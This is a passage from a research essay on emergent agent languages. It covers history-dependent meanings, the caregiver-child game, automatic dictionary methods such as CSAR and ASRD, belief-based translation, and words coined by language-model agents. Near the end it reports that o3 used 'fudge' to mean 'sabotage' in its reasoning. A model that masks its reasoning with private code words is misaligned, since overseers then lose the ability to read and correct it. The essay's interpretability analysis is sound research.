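Neither result directly concerns history-dependent meanings, but these could be much harder to learn. Suppose an asker has ten questions and three rounds. A newcomer has to learn ten meanings if they are stable and 30 if they depend on the round. If they depend on every earlier question without a regular pattern, it has to learn up to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110, and it will encounter most of them rarely. A rule such as "the first feature not yet requested" avoids this problem, because a newcomer can apply it to conversations it has never seen. New learners should therefore discourage memorised lists of meanings more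 than symbols that refer to earlier turns by a rule.

### From visible objects to earlier messages

None of these experiments on visible context tests whether an earlier message changes the meaning of a later one, but part of the theory still applies to earlier messages. Piantadosi and colleagues include earlier discourse in their definition of context, and an earlier message, like a visible object, can reduce the number of bits a sender needs. A small vocabulary creates the same incentive to reuse symbols.

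The receiver gets help from its surroundings that it doesn't get from the conversation's history. It can't choose the apple if the apple isn't in view, but without memory it may still choose an apple that the conversation ruled out two turns ago. In the board game Guess Who?, players turn down the faces they have ruled out, which makes the history visible. Neural agents usually have to keep it in their recurrent state. The success of a receiver that cannot interpret signals in context is therefore little evidence of what it could do with history.

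The sender can find history easier to use than visible context. It may not see the receiver's options, but with enough memory it can recall everything both agents have said.

Earlier conversation can also make people's language more stable. Winters and colleagues describe speakers who first have to distinguish a striped T-shirt from another T-shirt. Later, when only one T-shirt is in view, they often still call it "the striped T-shirt" because the earlier phrase has become a precedent. If speakers cared only about efficiency, they would say "the T-shirt", which is enough to identify it. We therefore can't assume that agents with a longer shared history will rely more on context.

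### A caregiver and a child

Bancerek and Zubek (2023) studied a game in which agents keep exchanging messages while the situation changes, in *The emergence of coordinative dialogue*. One agent, the child, has six needs, comparable to hunger or thirst, which become urgent at different speeds. Only the child can sense these needs, and only the other agent, the caregiver, can meet them, one at a time, over 20 rounds. Each agent has three symbols and an LSTM memory, and both receive a reward that reflects the child's overall condition.

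The researchers let the child speak in every round or every second round, and either let the caregiver reply or kept it silent. Any communication led to better care than none. When the child spoke in every round, the caregiver's replies made little difference. When it spoke in every second round, replies improved care to about the level seen when the child spoke in every round.

The caregiver learns about the world only through the child's messages. If its symbols stood for the child's needs, it could at best use them to repeat what the child had already told it. Bancerek and Zubek therefore treat the meaning of the caregiver's symbols as purely pragmatic, lying in how they affect the rest of the exchange. They compare the symbols to questions or exclamations, and suggest that the replies also serve as extra memory for the pair.

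Whether the child's symbols shift is a separate question. To see how strongly one part of the exchange determined another, the researchers calculated

RS(X | Y) = 1 − H(X | Y) / H(X)

which is 0 if X is independent of Y and 1 if Y completely determines X. The caregiver's action depended strongly on the child's symbol, most of all when the child spoke in every second round and the caregiver could reply. In the silent rounds, the action depended more on the caregiver's previous action. The caregiver more often met the three most urgent needs when the child spoke and the other three in the silent rounds.

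A stable code could produce this pattern. Each of the child's three symbols could stand for a pair of actions, one for an urgent need now and one for a less urgent need in the next round. Three pairs would cover all six needs. The caregiver would need its memory to carry out the second action, but each symbol would always mean the same pair.

When the child speaks in every round, there is no silent round for the second action. A caregiver that responded to each symbol with one fixed action could meet only three needs. To meet all six, it has to vary its response to a symbol, at random or by using what happened earlier. For example, a symbol could always mean "whichever of these two needs you met less recently", and the need it referred to would then depend on the history.

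The measurements compare only two variables at a time, so they can't show whether the caregiver used such a rule. A history swap on a trained caregiver could test this. Changing only the caregiver's latest reply would show whether its symbols affect what the child sends next.

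## When can people read a learned language?

People might be said to understand an invented code in any of four senses:

- **Decoding:** a trained classifier can recover information from the agents' messages.
- **Dictionary:** a person can list the symbols with their meanings.
- **Prediction:** a person can work out what the agents will send or do next.
- **Speaking:** a person can send symbols that get an agent to do what the person wants.

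Peters and colleagues call communication between agents and people a fundamental goal of the field, which requires people to speak the learned language as well as read it. Most studies only test whether messages can be decoded or try to write a dictionary, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

Suppose a sender reports whether an object is red or blue by sending one symbol on each of two turns. The first symbol is *a* or *b* at random. The second repeats the first if the object is red and differs from it if the object is blue. A classifier that sees both symbols can learn to name the colour every time. But on either turn, *a* and *b* each occur equally often with red and blue objects, so a dictionary couldn't define either symbol on its own. A person could still read and speak the code using the rule "two the same means red", but could never predict the first symbol.

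Speaking a learned language can be easier than reading it. If an agent uses eight symbols for "red", a reader has to know all eight, while a speaker needs only one that the agent understands. But speaking to an agent can also require a different language from the one it uses. In the fruit-and-tools game, each agent understood its partner's code but used another one itself, so a person who had learned to read an agent's messages would have needed its partner's code to reply. Even when people and models both use ordinary language, they may not develop shared conventions. People who repeatedly describe the same things to each other tend to settle on shorter and more stable descriptions. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), language models can form such conventions too, but people and models don't form them with each other.

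### What a classifier can show

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, used a classifier to recover an agent's situation from its messages. The agents work in pairs, starting in the corners of a five-by-five grid, and must both be on the treasure's square at the same time. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and broadcasts one of four symbols at every step. Some pairs invented their own code, while others used a fixed rule that chose the symbol from the treasure's direction. The classifier was right 58% of the time (±5 points) with the invented codes and 100% of the time with the fixed one, compared with 25% for guessing.

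The invented symbols therefore carried some information about the situation. Zhang also concludes that the code was opaque, but that doesn't follow. The situations the classifier had to recover were apparently the same four directions that defined the fixed code. If the agents had used their symbols for something else, such as their distance from the treasure, the classifier would have done badly even if the code were simple and stable.

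The score is also better than it looks, because a classifier that sees one symbol at a time could get at most 73% right if the four situations are equally common. Such a classifier always guesses the same situation for a given symbol, and each situation occurs in only a quarter of cases, so each symbol can add at most 25 percentage points to the score. After 300 of the 500 training games, two of the invented symbols made up 77% of all use, but they could add at most 50 points between them. The two rare symbols made up the other 23% of use and could add at most 23 points.

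We don't know whether the agents used each other's messages, and they hardly needed to. An agent that walks straight to the treasure arrives within eight steps and can wait there for its partner. Yet pairs with invented symbols took 28.7 steps on average, and pairs with the fixed code took 43.2. We should also be cautious about the measurements, because Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the invented symbols, and the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits.

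The result is not evidence for or against history-dependence, because these agents had no recurrent memory. The only part of the conversation they could use was the symbol their partner had just sent.

### Writing the dictionary automatically

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, present a program that writes a dictionary from a record of messages. It looks for morphemes, the smallest pieces of a message with a meaning of their own, like "re-" and "fire" in English. For each message, the record has to list what the message was about, such as "red" and "square". The program's name, CSAR, stands for its four steps:

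1. Count how often each string of neighbouring symbols occurs with each combination of meanings.
2. Select the string and meaning with the strongest link.
3. Ablate the pair, which means deleting it from every message where the two occur together.
4. Repeat with what is left.

The strength of a link is the mutual information

I(F; M) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where x is whether the string occurs in a message and y is whether the meaning applies to it. The sum therefore has four terms.

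In one of Boldt and Mortensen's examples, the record contains *s* for a square, *st* for a square with a cross in it, and *ct* for a circle with a cross in it. The symbol *t* occurs exactly when there is a cross. Once CSAR has paired *t* with the cross and deleted both, the record has *s* for two squares and *c* for a circle, and the remaining matches are easy. Deleting each pair keeps the program from assigning a meaning to the same part of a message twice.

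Nobody knows the true morphemes of an invented language, so Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages generated from known morphemes. They added complications such as synonyms, ambiguous forms, meaningless symbols and random word order. CSAR recovered the pairs of form and meaning much better than two older translation models, including IBM Model 1, on which the context-independence score relies. Most of CSAR's mistakes were a single extra or missing symbol or meaning. It did worst on small records, overlapping forms and non-compositional languages.

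It also gave sensible results for English, matching "-ed" with the past tense and both "bike" and "bicycle" with pictures of bicycles. Less certain matches were less exact, such as "sink" for a toothbrush, presumably because the two often appear in the same photograph.

Boldt and Mortensen then ran CSAR on five invented languages:

| What the sender describes | Dictionary entries | Synonymy (bits) | Polysemy (bits) |
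|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes with four values each | 223 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Eight attributes, each present or absent | 156 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| One picture | 1,124 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| A set of pictures with something in common | 396 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| A concept, with different pictures for the receiver | 351 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Synonymy is the uncertainty about which form the sender will use for a given meaning, and polysemy is the uncertainty about what a given form means. One bit of uncertainty equals a choice between two equally common options. The uncertainty in the third language is like having eight forms for every meaning and three meanings for every form. Synonymy was higher than polysemy in all five languages. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to the reward, since ambiguity makes agents fail but they lose no reward by using synonyms.

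Even a language with little ambiguity can need a long dictionary. The first game has only 16 values to name, but CSAR found 223 entries, whose forms averaged about three symbols. A dictionary of single symbols would have missed most of these entries.

The polysemy figures don't measure how often symbols changed meaning with context, because a word with one general meaning can also count as polysemous. In the English captions, CSAR listed "animals" once for cows and once for sheep. This raised the score in the same way as a symbol that meant "cow" on one turn and "sheep" on the next.

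CSAR can take neighbouring symbols into account by treating a string like "stop sign" as one unit. But each record in these tests was a single message without earlier turns, which a researcher could add. In the readable code from Task & Talk, the answer 1 meant blue after X, triangle after Y, and one of the styles after Z. Given only the answers, CSAR would list 1 with three meanings, a polysemy of 1.58 bits. If each record also included the question, the string "X 1" would share more mutual information with "blue" (0.18 bits) than 1 alone would (0.07 bits), so CSAR would select the longer string first. It should end up with the twelve pairs that make up the language.

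Adding earlier turns wouldn't solve turn-dependence, because CSAR treats a string as the same form wherever it occurs. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that CSAR could be extended to patterns that include a symbol's absolute position.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* presents a method that relies on the positions of symbols in messages. ASRD groups messages by an attribute of the image, such as its first shape. In each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol, and it treats positions that vary together as a unit. It then discards any position that has the same symbol in all the groups. It outputs a list of patterns and the attributes that go with them.

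The researchers tried ASRD on a game with one message, ten senders and ten receivers. One set of images showed two simple shapes in 100 combinations of shapes and arrangement. For senders with one type of image processing, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed. ASRD found six rules for the other three positions. For example, if the two shapes were different and both filled, all three positions held the symbol 10. No symbol indicated how the shapes were arranged.

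These agents, whose messages followed the clearest rules, picked the right image only 24% of the time. Agents given photographs of people, animals and round objects succeeded in about 95% of games, but their messages were harder to break into meaningful parts. For one sender, a whole string of seven symbols was associated with skateboarding.

ASRD is also strict, since a single exception in a group is enough to hide a rule. To reduce this problem, the researchers first removed messages that a sender used less than 15% of the time for a given combination. In a conversation, though, a symbol whose meaning depends on the history would regularly break the pattern. ASRD would leave it out, and a reader couldn't tell whether it was meaningless or its meaning had changed.

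### Translating by belief

An older method, from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), translates whole messages. The agents sent each other vectors of 64 real numbers, and the method matched each vector to a human word or phrase. There were no parallel texts to learn from because nobody speaks both languages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein instead proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

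Let xₐ be what the speaker sees, x_b what the listener sees, and z the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

p(xₐ | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | xₐ) · p(xₐ, x_b)

To translate a message, the program samples situations from the game and alternatives the speaker might have been in. It calculates what a listener should believe after the agent's message and after each human phrase. It then chooses the phrase for which the two sets of beliefs differ least on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This method avoids choosing a phrase just because people use it most often in the same situation, since a common phrase may be uninformative.

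Matching beliefs can give a different translation from matching actions. In one of the paper's examples, a language with a word for "hexagon" is translated into a language that has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". The translation that best matches beliefs is "many sides". But if the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size, the false translation "few sides" may be the one that makes it pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that, with a rational listener, rewards between 0 and 1 and an average divergence of at most D, this choice lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). For example, a divergence of 0.02 would lower it by at most 0.2.

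The method beat both random translation and co-occurrence in games about colours and birds. In a harder test, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. After reading a translated message, a simulated human listener had to say which of two situations the agent had been in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 77% for messages written by people and 85% for agents reading each other's messages.

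To test speaking, the researchers replayed a person's recorded moves and sent translations of that person's messages to an agent. The completion rate was 67%, compared with 64% for random translations and 71% for two agents together. Random translations did almost as well, so this is weak evidence that the agent understood the person.

The driving agents had recurrent memory, so the message z an agent sent depended on its state h as well as on what it saw, x, following p(z | x, h). But Andreas and colleagues trained the translator's model of the speaker without access to h, so it learns p(z | x), which averages over histories. The translator therefore can't handle symbols that depend on history. In the red-and-blue code, averaging over the first symbol makes the second equally likely to be *a* or *b* for either colour, so the second symbol would give the translator no information about colour.

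The principle could still work for such symbols if a researcher compared beliefs after a particular history, using p(z | x, h). Information already revealed in that history would then affect the interpretation of both the agent's message and the human phrase.

A history-dependent symbol may have a single perfect translation if the meaning of the human phrase depends on history in the same way. In the back-pointing code, for example, "the first feature not yet requested" would translate A after every history. A homograph would need a different translation whenever the history changed its meaning.

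### How large the dictionary gets

There is a good case that history-dependence makes a language unreadable. Suppose an asker has ten questions, the answers are yes or no, and a dictionary needs one entry for each meaning that a question could have in its context. Before round t there are 20ᵗ⁻¹ possible histories, so round t alone may need 10 × 20ᵗ⁻¹ entries. The totals depend on which part of the history matters:

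| Length of conversation | Nothing | Round number | Last question and answer | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 20 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 rounds | 10 | 30 | 210 | 4,210 |
| 5 rounds | 10 | 50 | 210 | 1,684,210 |
| 10 rounds | 10 | 100 | 210 | about 5.4 trillion |

Collecting enough examples would become infeasible well before ten rounds. Working out what a question means takes several examples with different images, but the fifth round alone has 1.6 million entries, so a million recorded conversations would provide less than one example per entry on average.

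Mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a reader interprets each turn correctly 95% of the time, but only if all the earlier interpretations were right. The chance of interpreting all ten turns of a conversation correctly is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If every symbol had a stable meaning, the reader would still have a 95% chance of interpreting the tenth turn correctly, even after earlier mistakes.

However, the table counts histories that could occur, and trained agents may use very few of them. If an asker always opens with the same question and chooses each later one based only on the answers so far, a five-round conversation has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 places where a question can occur. A person could read every such conversation with a dictionary of 31 entries. That might not be enough to speak the language, because asking a different question would create a history that isn't in the dictionary.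 An asker with private information, such as the faces in Guess Who?, would also produce more histories.

The rule for A in the back-pointing code could also replace a large table. With ten features, a table for A would need 1,023 rows, one for each set of features the asker may already have requested, including the empty set but not the full one.

The agents can't be using an arbitrary table with trillions of entries either, because a network with a million weights couldn't store one. Their code must have some regularity, but that regularity could be something nobody can put into words, such as a calculation over hundreds of numbers.

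A short rule can also be hard to find. Suppose the red-and-blue code is extended to twenty turns, with the first nineteen symbols chosen at random and the last chosen so that an even number of *b*'s means red and an odd number means blue. This rule fits in one line, but there are 1,048,576 possible messages, and any nineteen of a message's symbols give no information about the colour. A method that looks for links between colours and individual symbols or short strings would therefore find none.

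A context-dependent language can therefore still be readable if people can find a rule that covers conversations they haven't seen. Prediction tests this better than decoding does. A researcher can write down a rule based on some conversation histories, then use it to predict how the agents will respond after others.

### Words that language models coin

Agents built from language models already share a human language, but they can add their own words. On MoltBook, an online forum with more than 170,000 registered agents, agents coined "crustafarian" for followers of a religion that agents had founded there. At least 521 agents in over 80 sub-communities adopted the word.

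Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, examined whether MoltBook's vocabulary kept its meanings over eight weeks. For each week, they represented every word by a vector learned from the words around it, and measured how far the vectors moved from one week to the next. The average weekly change was 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on Reddit, a forum for people. The invented word "moltspay" was first used in similar contexts to payment tools such as "agentpay", and later in similar contexts to unrelated command-line tools.

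A word's vector can move because people or agents start discussing a different topic, even if its meaning stays the same. The nearest neighbours of "crustafarian" changed from words like "tenets" to "scripture" and "taoism", perhaps because agents had begun comparing their religion with others while still using the word for the same followers.

Part of the measured drift was also noise. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the data across time, MoltBook still scored 0.101, while PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people, scored 0.017. Subtracting these scores from the original ones, a rough correction, reduces MoltBook's drift from twice PTT's to about 1.3 times.

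Other studies measure whether a new word catches on. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) placed four agents in a simulated Korean online community for twelve episodes without telling them to coin anything. They then asked each agent separately whether a name had emerged for the thing under discussion. At least two agents agreed on a name in every community that used GPT-5.6 sol or Gemini 3 Flash, but in none that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Agreement on a name at the end doesn't show whether the agents had used it consistently. The word novelty rate in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* has a similar limit, because it falls when a speaker reuses earlier words, even if the speaker uses them to mean something else.

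Coined words can settle when agents have a lasting record of what they name. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) had agents invent names for images of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent kept a private memory that linked images to words, with a score for its confidence in each word. Populations of two to twenty agents all reached at least 95% consensus, which took about 16 rounds for two agents with three images and about 4,570 for twenty agents with ten. When five agents named five images over 200 rounds, the last disagreement came at round 165. But both agents in a round saw the same image and only had to choose the same word for it, so the game didn't test whether an agent that heard the word could find the right image.

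A written record doesn't guarantee that meanings stay the same. Talebirad and colleagues found that some senders with private notebooks reassigned an existing message to a different object partway through a run, which they call convention drift. With 27 possible messages, accuracy fell from 77% in games 101–150 to 65% in the last 50. After reading the notebooks, they attribute the fall to drift, but they don't count the reassignments. With only three runs and wide variation between them, the fall could also be due to chance.

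The notebooks can help human readers, because an agent may write its own dictionary. One sender recorded that A meant red, B small, C blue, D circle and E square, and that it should mention size only when necessary. Its partner listed whole messages instead and chose the right object 88% of the time. Both records described the same working code, but only the sender's would help a person understand a new combination. A reader would also have to check that the sender followed its own notes.

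Agents can test each other's vocabulary directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes certifying a term only if agents apply it to the same events in nearly the same way, and retesting it later to detect drift. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The paper also mentions a report that OpenAI's model o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. Such a word is easy to add to a dictionary once someone notices it, but a reader who assumes it has its ordinary English meaning may never notice the difference.

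None of these studies ran a history swap on a coined term, which would test whether agents use the term the same way after a different conversation. Certification could include this test by presenting each event several times, each time after a different conversation. A term would pass only if the agents applied it to the same events every time.
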